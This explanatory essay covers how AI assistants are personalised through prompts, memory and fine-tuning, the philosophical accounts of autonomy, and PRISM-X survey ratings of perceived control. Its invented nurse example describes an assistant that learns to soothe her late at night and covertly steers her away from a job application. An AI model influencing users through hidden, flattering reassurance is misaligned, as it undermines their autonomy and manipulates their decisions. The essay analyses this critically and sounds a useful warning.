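# Personalising AI assistants while keeping users in control: the autonomy concern and how people weigh it

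## How is an AI assistant personalised, and at which points can the user control it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. Without information about the user, such a model gives everybody much the same answer to the same question. Personalisation adapts an assistant's responses to one individual, using information the person gave or the system inferred. Hundreds of millions of people now use assistants with some form of personalisation, and its most obvious benefit is that they don't have to explain themselves again in every conversation.

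The worry about personalisation is about autonomy, a person's capacity to form, endorse and act on their own aims. An assistant that keeps to what someone asked of it may serve those aims well. But the same methods can also use information the person never knowingly supplied, and tilt the answers in a direction they did not choose. Which of these happens depends a good deal on technical details. This section illustrates them with an invented user, a vegetarian nurse who dislikes long answers. After a night shift, she asks her assistant what to cook.

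### Changing the text around the question

A language model produces each reply from a single stretch of text, its context. The nurse sees only her question and the conversation so far, but the context usually contains more, starting with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the assistant's software adds to every request. The model itself stores nothing after it replies, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The app around the model stores text and adds it to the context later. Most personalisation therefore means choosing which extra text to add.

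Sampson and Bogen (2025) list the additions in *It's (Getting) Personal*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit. The simplest is a written instruction that the user saves once and the app inserts every time. The app can also insert account details such as age, language or location. Within a conversation, it may include earlier messages word for word or replace them with a summary when space runs short. Memory, meaning information an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones, needs a store outside the model and a search step that finds what is relevant to the new question. That search often compares meanings instead of keywords, so a question about dinner can bring up a note about vegetarianism that never mentions dinner.

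The search can cover more than old chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. But a stored fact affects the answer only if the search finds it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the quality of that search as the limit on all methods of this kind. If the search misses the note about the nurse's diet, the assistant may still give her a chicken recipe.

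In the *PRISM-X* experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to personalised and ordinary models without knowing which was which. One personalised prompt gave the model the person's demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. A richer prompt added the person's own written preferences and a profile that another model, GPT-4o, had composed from their survey answers and their past choices between replies. This prompt ended with an instruction to answer "without mentioning anything about the user description".

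The paper includes one of these profiles, of a retired man aged between 55 and 64. He had written that people are stronger in unity and achieve more through teamwork. GPT-4o turned this into a worldview that puts collective achievement above individualism, although he had not mentioned individualism. The inference is small and may be right, but it would appear in the prompt alongside his age and schooling, and he would have no opportunity to dispute it.

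### Changing the model itself

The other route changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a context into a reply. In preference fine-tuning, people choose between answers, and further training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they chose. Kirk and colleagues trained two models this way, using ratings from an earlier study in which 1,500 people in 75 countries scored competing answers on a slider.

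Their first model pooled everyone's ratings. If the nurse had been one of the 1,500 raters and the others had tended to prefer long answers, she would have got long answers too, despite preferring short ones. Strictly speaking, this is not personalisation, although Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can still learn what people tend to want when they ask a certain kind of question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to pooling because a single reward signal for everybody erases the differences between them.

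For the second model, training produced ten "soft tokens" per participant. These are strings of numbers that go in front of the question in place of words, and people cannot read them. The software builds each person's set by mixing ten shared components in different proportions, so the set does not come from the participant alone. The training objective balances fit to the individual against fit to people in general. A new user gets a generic set.

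Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that sharing feedback among people with similar preferences often helps, because one person seldom gives enough for a model to learn from. The nurse's "own" model would therefore be partly a model of people who rate answers as she does. Xie and colleagues also describe techniques that fall between the two routes, which leave the weights unchanged and shift the odds of each candidate word while the model is writing.

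Training an assistant on a single person's ratings is still mostly confined to research. Deployed assistants typically personalise through the system prompt, according to Kirk and colleagues, and Sampson and Bogen found that developers who fine-tune mostly do so for a sector or a customer group. The argument for combining training with prompting is that each makes up for a weakness of the other. Prompts are easy and quick to change, but they have limited space, so the app has to summarise a long history and lose detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* also argues that prompting is better at guiding surface behaviour than at changing underlying patterns of reasoning.

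### Six sources of information about one nurse

Kirk and colleagues also asked their participants about six kinds of information that an assistant might adapt to. The experiment used three of them (written preferences, ratings and demographics), and the other three were hypothetical. For the nurse, the six would look roughly like this.

| Source | What the system receives | What it must infer | What she could see |
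|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | "I'm vegetarian. Keep it short." | How short, and when her diet is relevant | Her own words |
| Ratings | Her choice of a four-line recipe over a two-page one | Whether the length or the ingredients decided it | Her past choices, at most |
| Demographics | Age, gender, education, perhaps occupation | Nearly everything about what she wants | The form, if she filled one in |
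| Chat history | All her earlier conversations, including one about a sore back | Which remarks still hold | The chats, and perhaps the notes made from them |
| Psychological traits | An estimate of her mood or personality, usually worked out from other data | The trait, and then what to do about it | A profile entry, if the company displays it |
| Physical reactions | Camera images of her face and eyes | Whether she frowned at the answer or at her aching feet | The camera |

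The first two are active methods, which personalise from input the user deliberately provides for that purpose. The remaining four are passive methods, which use or infer information without such deliberate input. Kirk and colleagues make this useful distinction, but some cases have elements of both.

Demographics don't always fit the passive label. If the nurse types her occupation into a settings page so that medical answers will skip the basics, she has supplied it for that purpose. The label fits better when the app reuses what she entered at sign-up, or guesses. Either way, the system infers what style of answer suits a 38-year-old nurse. Such inferences can go wrong. In an example from Sampson and Bogen, a system that simplifies its explanations for someone with limited English might also narrow the range of professions it recommends to them.

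Memory can be active, when the user asks the assistant to save something, or passive, when the software saves it without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, uses "I'm vegetarian" as its example of a preference that the assistant should carry forward. A user might ask ChatGPT to remember this, or the software might pick it up from a passing remark about lunch.

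The second route, saving a memory without an explicit request, seems to be far more common. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the donated records of 80 ChatGPT users and found an explicit request behind only 84 of them, or 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found no such request behind more than 95% of entries from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched the user's preceding message for phrases like "remember this", so they will have missed requests worded differently, but they would have to have missed a very large share of requests to change this conclusion.

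Users may welcome a memory they didn't ask the assistant to save, and Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory that is accurate when saved can still mislead later. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory condensed temporary symptoms into lasting traits. For example, if a nurse complains of a sore back in March, the assistant may still treat her as having a back condition in December.

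Psychological traits look less hypothetical in these records than in Kirk and colleagues' survey. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the memories, including one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. That figure may be too high, because GPT-4o did the labelling and the category was broad enough to include desires and intentions, so a plan to learn Spanish would presumably count. Even if the true share is much lower, an assistant that keeps notes on conversations will collect some of this material, whether or not anyone intended to build a personality profile.

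Both audits describe ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 uses a background process called "dreaming" to review many past conversations and keep a summary of them up to date. An early version had supplemented the list since April 2025. Updating is useful because a note about a trip in July, for example, should read differently in August. It also means that less of what the assistant retains depends on users asking it to remember something.

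### Where the user can hold control

Suppose the nurse wants a say in all this. She could have one at four points:

- Collection: which information reaches the system, and whether she chose to send it.
- Inference: what the system concludes from that information.
- Application: which facts and conclusions shape a particular reply.
- Remedy: whether she can inspect what the system holds, correct it, switch it off, delete it, or take it to another service.

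Her written instruction does very well on the first and last of these, because she can reread it, change it or paste it into a rival assistant. She has less control over how the assistant applies it. If she asks about protein for a patient recovering from surgery, the assistant might leave out fish and chicken because "vegetarian" is in its context. She did not ask for that, and she may not notice unless the reply mentions her diet. Sampson and Bogen raise a similar problem with health information. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness to get advice on symptoms may not want the illness to influence unrelated answers or advertising, and an all-or-nothing switch does not let them make that distinction. The assistant can also apply personal information before it writes a reply. OpenAI's help page explains that memory can refine a web search, so the nurse's diet may determine which restaurants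 the assistant finds.

Ratings give the user control at different points. She can control collection by declining to rate anything. If her ratings go into soft tokens, she can't control inference, because there is no statement of what the system concluded for her to read or correct. Switching off personalisation would be easy in Kirk and colleagues' design, where a generic set of tokens could replace hers. Deletion would be much harder, because her choices also helped shape weights that all users share, and Sampson and Bogen note that removing information from a trained model is difficult. She could hardly take her soft tokens elsewhere, because they would be of no use in another company's model.

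GPT-4o, however, turned the same kind of ratings into plain English paragraphs, which the nurse could read, dispute and take elsewhere if somebody showed them to her. The source and the act of rating are the same in both cases, and only the form in which the system stores its conclusions differs. Calling a method active therefore tells us how the system got the information, but not what happens to it afterwards.

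By contrast, passive methods can give users little control over collection but a fair number of remedies afterwards. ChatGPT's memory draws on ordinary conversation, so unless the nurse turns it off or uses a temporary chat, she can limit what it collects only by watching what she types. She can, however, open a summary and correct it. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit things and that the original source stays stored when a user tells ChatGPT not to mention a subject again, so that instruction changes only how the information is applied.

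User modelling gives the user the least control. The software summarises patterns in a person's behaviour, often as a string of numbers, and feeds the summary to the model along with the question. Sampson and Bogen observe that it can be difficult to determine which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone to show them to the user or let the user control them. The company would have to identify those characteristics before it could do either.

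A user's effective control is what they can actually see, change, stop or catch, and a long settings page does not guarantee much of it. Sampson and Bogen doubt that people can make informed choices about their data across dozens or hundreds of services. A nurse who has just finished a night shift, for example, is unlikely to review her assistant's memory summary.

### Two things called autonomy

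So far, "autonomy" has meant the nurse's autonomy. Much writing about AI also calls an agent autonomous when it plans and carries out tasks by itself. A clearer name for that is agent independence, meaning how far an AI system acts without asking its user. The two subjects are easily confused because the same products can be both personalised and independent. Sampson and Bogen attribute part of the push for more personal assistants to the ambition to build agents that act on people's behalf. An agent that shops for someone, for example, needs to know what they eat.

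But an agent's independence and the user's autonomy can vary separately. The nurse might tell an agent to order a week of vegetarian groceries for under £60 without asking her any questions. The agent then acts very independently, but her autonomy is intact because she chose the aim and decided to delegate. A chatbot that cannot order anything might still undermine her autonomy by steering what she eats through a profile she has never seen. Independence does matter to her when the system makes a bad inference, because an agent can act on it. If a chatbot wrongly infers that she has given up dairy, she can ignore the recipe it suggests, whereas an agent would have oat milk delivered to her.

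## What is autonomy, and can personalisation both support and undermine it?

If an assistant wrongly concludes that the nurse has given up dairy, she finds out when the oat milk arrives. A conclusion about what comforts her is much harder to notice. Suppose that on nights off when she can't sleep, she starts writing to the assistant about work, worrying about whether she double-checked a dose or whether a colleague is annoyed with her. Some replies reassure her, and others suggest what she could check in the morning. After the reassuring ones, she types "thank you" and goes to bed. The memory system keeps a note that she responds well to reassurance, and over two months the late-night answers become steadily more soothing, although nobody at the company has decided that she needs comforting. When she asks at one in the morning whether she should apply for the ward manager's job, the assistant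 replies that she already does valuable work and has nothing to prove. She feels better and lets the deadline pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind the action. The nurse was free to apply, but her wish to leave things as they were may not have been her own. The main accounts of autonomy differ in how much weight they give to forming, endorsing and acting on one's own aims.

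### Endorsing the desire one acts on

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observed that people want things and also want to have, or be rid of, some of their own wants. The nurse's wish for comfort at one in the morning is a first-order desire. She may also have a second-order desire to be someone who can do without that comfort. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves a person to act their "will", and the wish for a particular desire to be their will a "second-order volition". On this account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want.

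Frankfurt's examples were three drug addicts who cannot resist their cravings. One hates his addiction and always loses the struggle against it. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to act on the craving. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. Although this willing addict could not stop if he tried, Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

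The nurse can presumably resist a kind word, but her case could have any of these structures, and the chat log would look the same in each. She may want to stop seeking comfort and think properly about her career, in which case the assistant has strengthened the desire she was trying to overcome. She may be glad of some comfort after a hard week and still stand by that the next morning. Or she may never have thought about it, which is probably the most common case.

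The standard objection is that this leads to a regress. If a desire becomes hers because she endorses it, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the regress, since someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on her work has no further question to settle. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of theory that respond to the regress differently. On structural accounts such as Frankfurt's, autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together now, while on procedural accounts it also depends on how the person came to endorse them.

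The difference matters when somebody else has shaped a person's desires. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. By the same reasoning, if the nurse wholeheartedly wants reassurance, she accepts it freely even if the software cultivated that desire. Frankfurt also thought that someone who unknowingly loses an option may keep a will as free as before. An assistant that stopped mentioning promotions without telling her would therefore leave her freedom of will intact, which suggests that people care about more here than freedom of will in this sense.

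### Where the desire came from

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, kept the idea that people are autonomous only when they identify with what motivates them, but added that the process of identification must meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later wording of this condition, that outside influence must not make the process "in some way alien to the individual".

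If the assistant also tells the nurse every night that she is too hard on herself, she may come to believe it and sincerely approve of her wish for comfort. For Frankfurt that approval is enough for autonomy, but for Dworkin it also matters how she reached it. The conclusion is hers if she weighs the idea, discusses it with her sister and decides it is true. But if she reaches it because the assistant has stopped mentioning anything against it, the assistant has selected what she reflects on.

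Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires too. Hyun concludes that people need authentic values before they can exercise autonomy, and defines authentic values partly as those formed without coercion or manipulation.

Every desire has a history, and people choose very little of it. The nurse got her values from her parents, her training and the wards she happened to work on. A historical account of autonomy therefore needs some way to tell harmful influence from ordinary upbringing, and banning "manipulation" doesn't help until that word is defined. A rough test would be to tell her the full history of the desire and see whether she still stands by it. She might not mind learning that the assistant dropped its practical suggestions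 because the comforting replies got more thanks, or she might be appalled. This test separates cases that Frankfurt's account treats alike, but it isn't perfect. A thoroughly indoctrinated person could approve of the indoctrination, and Vice argues that even someone who meets both of Dworkin's conditions may fall short of autonomy.

### Other people, and the feeling of acting freely

The nurse example has so far considered only her own desires. On relational accounts of autonomy, relationships and social circumstances also help to make a person autonomous, or prevent it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) adopt a view of this kind in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They write that social expectations can push people into stereotyped choices, but that we also learn from other people what an independent decision is and get a rich set of options from them.

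On this view, it matters who else the nurse talks to. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of recommendation algorithms, Brown (2026) stresses how much people learn about themselves from those who know them well. Brown's example is a mother who asks her son, a would-be oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. The assistant strengthens such relationships if it helps the nurse work out what to ask her manager, but it weakens her autonomy if it replaces the phone call to her sister, who would have told her to apply, even if the nurse gladly accepts the comfort.

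Relational accounts can also make outsiders too confident that someone lacks autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have judged members of oppressed groups non-autonomous because their circumstances kept them from meeting some criterion. That is a good reason not to discount the nurse's decision just because she likes reassurance.

The best-known account of autonomy in psychology is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside competence and relatedness. People satisfy this need when they experience their actions as their own rather than as the result of pressure. The pressure can be internal, as when someone acts to escape guilt or anxiety. So the nurse who opens the app because she cannot bear to worry any longer is already acting under pressure before the assistant replies. A calming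 answer may relieve that pressure and let her think, but it may also lead her to believe that she cannot sleep without asking.

The main practical advantage of this account is that researchers can ask people whether they feel they are acting freely. Its weakness is that people may feel just as free under an influence they don't notice, even if they have little effective control.

### The argument that personalisation supports autonomy

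Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that when everyone gets the same model, its developer and a small group of paid workers decide how long, how blunt and how comforting its answers should be. Five contractors supplied half of the feedback data for one early system, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. Larger groups would not make the result neutral, because a model trained on pooled ratings still reflects the majority's preferences.

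Kirk and colleagues argue that personalisation can increase autonomy by moving such decisions from the developer to the user. They admit that this may sound odd, given how much others have written about tailored advertising and recommendation systems taking autonomy away. They think the outcome depends on how power is divided between the algorithm and the user. Users with enough power may come to see themselves as the source of what the assistant does, an idea close to Deci and Ryan's. They add that the benefit arises only if there are sufficient protections on how personal data is collected, because autonomy depends on "unpressured" engagement.

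The premise that a default always reflects somebody's preferences is hard to dispute, but the premise that personalisation hands the decision to the user is true of only some methods. If the nurse writes "When I ask about my career, give me the case for and against", she makes a decision that the developer would otherwise have made for her. If the memory system infers that she likes reassurance, that inference replaces the developer's general rule without her having decided anything.

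*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, makes much the same distinction between methods that engage the user in conscious reflection and methods that do not. It also explicitly avoids claiming that personalisation, especially from implicit signals, must lead to results that users would endorse on reflection. The argument therefore supports active methods much better than passive ones.

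The condition about pressure is more demanding than it looks. A company would violate it by requiring users to turn on memory to get a free account, or by asking the nurse every week until she agreed. But if anxiety counts as pressure, as it does in self-determination theory, then she is also under pressure when she discloses things at one in the morning, even if the company does nothing wrong. A strict reading would rule out learning from the conversations in which people reveal most about themselves.

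Control also takes work. Kirk and colleagues describe feedback as volunteer labour, and worry that minority groups whose needs differ most from the default will have to do the most. If the nurse is too tired to use her right to decide, that right does little for her autonomy. Kirk and colleagues would also let governments and companies set outer limits on what users may choose.

### Hidden influence

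An assistant that has learned when its user is easiest to soothe has information that a salesman could exploit. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They argue that digital technology is unusually good at this because it gathers evidence of people's weaknesses, adapts to each person as they use it, and goes unnoticed once it is familiar. They also hold that manipulation always harms autonomy, because it leads people to act for reasons that aren't authentically theirs, and sometimes towards ends they haven't chosen.

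In one of their examples, which is very close to the nurse's situation, a psychiatrist advertises to people who are probably depressed, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. They also mention a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising.

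The nurse's case differs from the definition in one respect: nobody intended to soothe her into missing a deadline, whereas the psychiatrist chose the timing on purpose. The company did intend its general policy of giving people more of whatever they respond to, and perhaps that is enough. Alternatively, influence could count as manipulative when the people responsible for it don't care whether it helps someone see their own reasons. That would cover the assistant, but also much careless advice from friends and relatives.

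It is easier to show that the influence is hidden. Susser and colleagues consider an influence hidden when the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Even if the system stored the pattern as a readable note instead of a string of numbers, the nurse would still have to suspect that the note had affected the answer about the job to discover the influence.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that tactful people do the same. The nurse's sister chooses her words to suit the hour and the nurse's mood, and doesn't say so. Most personalisation of tone is probably no worse than tact. But people can usually understand the influences around them and allow for them, which is why, as Susser and colleagues put it, we don't feel constantly manipulated. The nurse knows that her sister hates conflict, and can discount her advice accordingly. She knows nothing comparable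 about the assistant, and might reasonably expect it to give the same career advice at any hour.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful even when it benefits its target, because it damages the process of deciding. So the company would not fix the problem with the late-night assistant by secretly making it withhold comfort to make the nurse more ambitious. She might get a better job, but she would again be acting on influences she could not see. Susser and colleagues do allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify the harm, but a promotion is hardly large enough. Experiments would have to measure how strongly assistants sway people's beliefs and decisions, but the argument holds if there is any effect that the target cannot detect.

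### Desires that behaviour reveals and desires people endorse

An influence could be entirely open and still serve the wrong desire. Brown argues this about social media feeds, which rank posts mainly by predicted behaviour. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that weights a predicted share ten times as heavily as a predicted like, and a predicted comment three times as heavily as a like. The formula deducts points for clickbait and fake accounts, but it has no term for whether people are glad afterwards that they saw the post.

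The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer a person's preferences from their choices alone, because the same choice can come from very different states of mind. Brown gives the example of someone who stops scrolling while a video plays for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed the video, found it merely eye-catching, hated it, or stopped because their spouse started talking. A system that records only the twelve seconds will respond in every case by showing more videos of the same kind, even if the viewer thinks such videos are a waste of time and would like to stop watching them.

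The nurse's "thank you" is just as ambiguous. She may have said it because the reply helped, to be polite, or because she had given up on getting a useful answer and was going to bed. In Frankfurt's terms, behaviour shows which desire a person acted on, but not whether they wanted to be moved by it. An unwilling addict and a willing one buy the same drug, so a system that learns from purchases would supply both.

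This gap is wide enough to affect what people do. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although no one paid them to do so, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people apparently want help resisting habits that their behaviour alone would suggest they prefer.

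Assistants do have an advantage over feeds, because their users write in sentences. The nurse might say "I wish I didn't need to ask you this every night", which is direct evidence of a second-order desire that clicks could not provide. Brown also suggests that recommendation systems should ask people what they want to see, possibly in conversation. The argument is therefore weaker against an assistant that gives the nurse's words more weight than her habits. It still applies to one that learns from thanks and return visits. It also applies to one that learns from ratings, because even though rating an answer is a deliberate act, the nurse would probably give the comforting answer the higher score at one in the morning.

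An assistant also shouldn't have to serve only the desires its user endorses. People who aspire to read philosophy are entitled to a detective novel, and software that kept steering them back to philosophy would be tiresome and not very respectful. The assistant could ask people which of their desires to act on, but some won't have an answer. Frankfurt recognised that second-order desires can conflict too, and that a person with an unresolved conflict may have no settled view about which desire should prevail. On Tuesday afternoon, for example, the nurse may want to be braver, but by that night want to be the kind of person who leaves things as they are.

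### Fixing people in their present preferences

Even an accurate record of what someone endorses describes only their past views. Kirk and colleagues worry about a feedback loop familiar from recommendation systems, in which the system learns from a person's reactions what to show next, and the person can react only to what it has shown. Designers of such systems call this the problem of missing ratings. The nurse's assistant has no evidence of how she would respond to a frank discussion of management jobs, because it has stopped offering her one. Each further "thank you" seems to confirm that it was right to stop.

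Kirk and colleagues expect people in this position to behave more and more like their past selves. If the system also fills gaps in its knowledge from similar users, they may come to behave more like those users as well. This would reduce their autonomy in forming aims, because the capacity to form aims includes the capacity to revise them, which takes some contact with alternatives. The nurse might then undergo what philosophers call adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what no longer seems available to them. If nobody mentions the ward manager's job for a year, she may sincerely report that it never interested her.

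One premise here is that the system cannot keep up with change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* observes that what people want from an answer shifts with their expertise, urgency and emotional state, and that a static model of their preferences will miss these changes. A memory system that keeps revising its summary of the user, as ChatGPT's now does, can adapt when a nurse becomes more experienced and wants more technical answers, but it cannot as easily detect an interest that its own answers have kept a user from developing.

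Stability is not always a loss, either. Brown suggests that an authentic life may require some commitment, since a person who decided every week who to become would hardly seem authentic. If the nurse has wanted short answers for three years, the assistant does not restrict her by continuing to give them.

The best counter-evidence is that personalisation sometimes helps people see themselves differently. Brown recounts how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations raised a question that she had not been asking. An assistant could do something similar for the nurse by pointing out that she has brought up the ward's staffing problems eleven times since June, and asking whether she would like to be the one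 who deals with them. The loop therefore results from how designers choose to use personal information, not from using it at all. But companies that measure success by immediate satisfaction have little reason to design assistants that ask such questions, because an unexpected question at one in the morning will often get a worse rating than a soothing answer.

### Being classified by others

House learned something true from the category the software seemed to have put her in, but others may learn something false or never find out that they were categorised. The evidence behind a category can be very slight. Kirk and colleagues describe a research project in which a language model drew up numerical profiles of speakers' values. The model treated "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker valued benevolence, and a remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as evidence of valuing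 power and conformity.

Kirk and colleagues object that such profiling categorises people without their consent, and could amount to an attack on their autonomy to define their own identity. The objection assumes that people should have a say in how others describe them, which is too strong if taken literally. No one has sole authority over what friends, doctors or employers think of them, and the nurse has no right to stop her colleagues from considering her anxious. The objection is more defensible if it concerns what happens after the classification, because software that files her under "anxious" will act on the label in many conversations, and she cannot argue with it as she could with a colleague.

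The nurse may also come to believe the label herself. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives to correct this. But the system may have been responding mainly to her neighbourhood, so Farah may have changed her life to correct a trait she doesn't have. Similarly, if the nurse notices that the assistant always speaks to her gently, she may infer that she comes across as fragile, when the system has only learned that people who write after midnight tend to like gentle answers.

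Brown also considers an objection from the philosopher Casey Doyle, that statistics about similar people cannot tell someone what she believes or intends, because that is up to her. Brown replies that the objection applies to deferring to an algorithm, but not to letting its output raise a question, as House did. The reply seems right, but to consider the question sensibly, a person needs to know what the output is based on. "Users like you" is useless to Farah unless the company tells her whether it means people who behave like her or people who live near her. Brown acknowledges that such explanations are still technically difficult for the most complex systems.

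### If the user had chosen every setting

Suppose the company overcomes these difficulties, and the assistant collects nothing without asking, shows the nurse each conclusion in plain English, explains which ones shaped a reply, and lets her change any of them. Most of the complaint about classification disappears, because she can now see the word "anxious" and delete it. The objection about hidden influence also loses its central premise, because the influence is no longer hidden, at least when she checks.

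It can return as she gets used to the assistant. Susser and colleagues observe that people stop attending to technology they use every day. If the nurse chose a setting called "be gentle with me" in March, she may have forgotten about it by December, when she asks about the ward manager's job. Nobody is manipulating her, and she could find the setting in seconds if she thought of it, but she would be weighing the advice without knowing that the setting had made it gentler.

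Control helps the user act on desires she endorses only if she sets the controls while thinking clearly. A written instruction lets her prioritise the desire she endorses over the one she doesn't, much as the phone users did with their limits. But she can also write "just tell me it will be fine" on a bad night, and the assistant will then serve a desire she rejects the next morning. The company could make her daytime instructions hard to change after midnight. This would protect her daytime wishes by giving her less control at night, and it isn't obvious that respecting her autonomy always means putting those wishes first. None of this would satisfy Hyun, who thinks the history of a user's values matters. If months of soothing conversation have shaped what the user approves of, she will choose settings to match.

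Giving users control barely weakens the argument that personalisation fixes their preferences in place. Kirk and colleagues note that people can become more like their past selves even when they take an active part in personalisation, and in the 2024 revision they warn that explicit ratings reinforce selection effects more than implicit learning does. Greater control may even make the problem worse. Brown points out that if Spotify had only ever played what House asked for, she would probably never have asked for the sapphic playlist.

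Brown suggests that the system ask the user about the pattern. One afternoon, the assistant could tell the nurse that most of its late-night answers are now reassurance, and ask whether she wants that to continue. This would give her a reason to reconsider without deciding for her. Someone at the company would still have to choose which patterns to raise and how often. The nurse can't make that choice herself because she hasn't noticed the patterns that matter most.

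## Which personalisation methods do people say leave them in control?

In 2025, at the end of the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues asked all 530 participants how much control they would have if an assistant used each of the six sources of information from the nurse's table. On average, participants thought written instructions would leave them most in control and a camera watching their faces least. Chat history scored lower on control than its usefulness would suggest. The order of the six is fairly secure, but what people were reacting to when they gave their ratings is much less clear.

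### Six methods and three questions

Participants read a one-sentence description of each method. With stated preferences, the model learns from a person's plain-language instructions about how to behave. With ratings, it learns from how the person scored or ranked its answers, "like the answers you gave in this study". With demographics, it receives basic facts such as age, gender or education level and adapts to them. With full chat history, it can access all of the person's previous conversations and learns "implicitly" from how they responded. Psychological characteristics covered mood, personality traits and mental health. With physical reactions, the model uses a camera to track things like facial expressions and eye movements.

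Participants rated their agreement with three statements about each method, using sliders from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). The statements were that the method would make the AI more useful to them, that they would feel comfortable with it, and that it "still lets me keep control and preserve my autonomy" in how the AI adapts its answers.

This is narrower than autonomy in the philosophers' sense because it concerns only control over the personalisation. The worry about the nurse was that months of soothing answers had affected what she wanted. She could truthfully agree that her instruction to keep answers short leaves her in control of how the assistant adapts, and still let the deadline for the ward manager's job pass. The ratings therefore measure how much control people expect a method to leave them.

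### From the statistical model to the scores

Each participant gave up to 18 ratings, and 18 ratings from one person are not 18 independent pieces of evidence. An enthusiast may put every slider near the top, while a sceptic puts them all near the bottom. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which gives each person a baseline of their own and estimates how far each method moves people's ratings on average. For the autonomy question, it amounts to this:

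rating = 73.63 + difference for the method + the person's own tendency + whatever is left over

The 73.63 is the average for stated preferences, the method the model compares all the others with. The average for chat history is 73.63 − 15.33 = 58.30. Personal tendencies average out to zero across the sample. The same calculation for every method and question gives the following scores, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

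| Method | Usefulness | Autonomy | Comfort | Usefulness minus autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences (active) | 76.9 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 3.3 |
| Ratings (active) | 73.7 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 4.1 |
| Chat history (passive) | 71.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 13.0 |
| Demographics (passive) | 63.9 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 5.9 |
| Psychological traits (passive) | 55.7 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 9.1 |
| Physical reactions (passive) | 41.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 7.5 |

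The middle of the slider is 50, so participants on average mildly agreed that chat history and demographics would leave them in control, were close to neutral about psychological traits, and disagreed about the camera. Each method's difference from stated preferences has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The 0.3-point gap between chat history and demographics is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but every other drop from one method to the next in the autonomy column is larger than chance would readily produce.

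Participants differed a lot around these averages. In the autonomy model, people's general tendencies have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and single ratings vary by another 20 or so around them. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, nearly four in ten participants would have rated chat history below the midpoint, and more than a quarter would have rated the camera above it, despite its average of 34. These shares are only a rough guide, because ratings on a slider with fixed ends are never quite bell-shaped, but they suggest that some people would feel in control with a camera running.

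### Useful, but with less control

Chat history stands out in the last column. Participants expected it to be nearly as useful as ratings, only 2.4 points apart, but scored it 11 points lower on autonomy. The nurse might feel the same way about an assistant that draws on all her past chats. She wouldn't have to repeat details about her diet, shifts or sore back, but she would have little idea which of them had influenced a particular answer.

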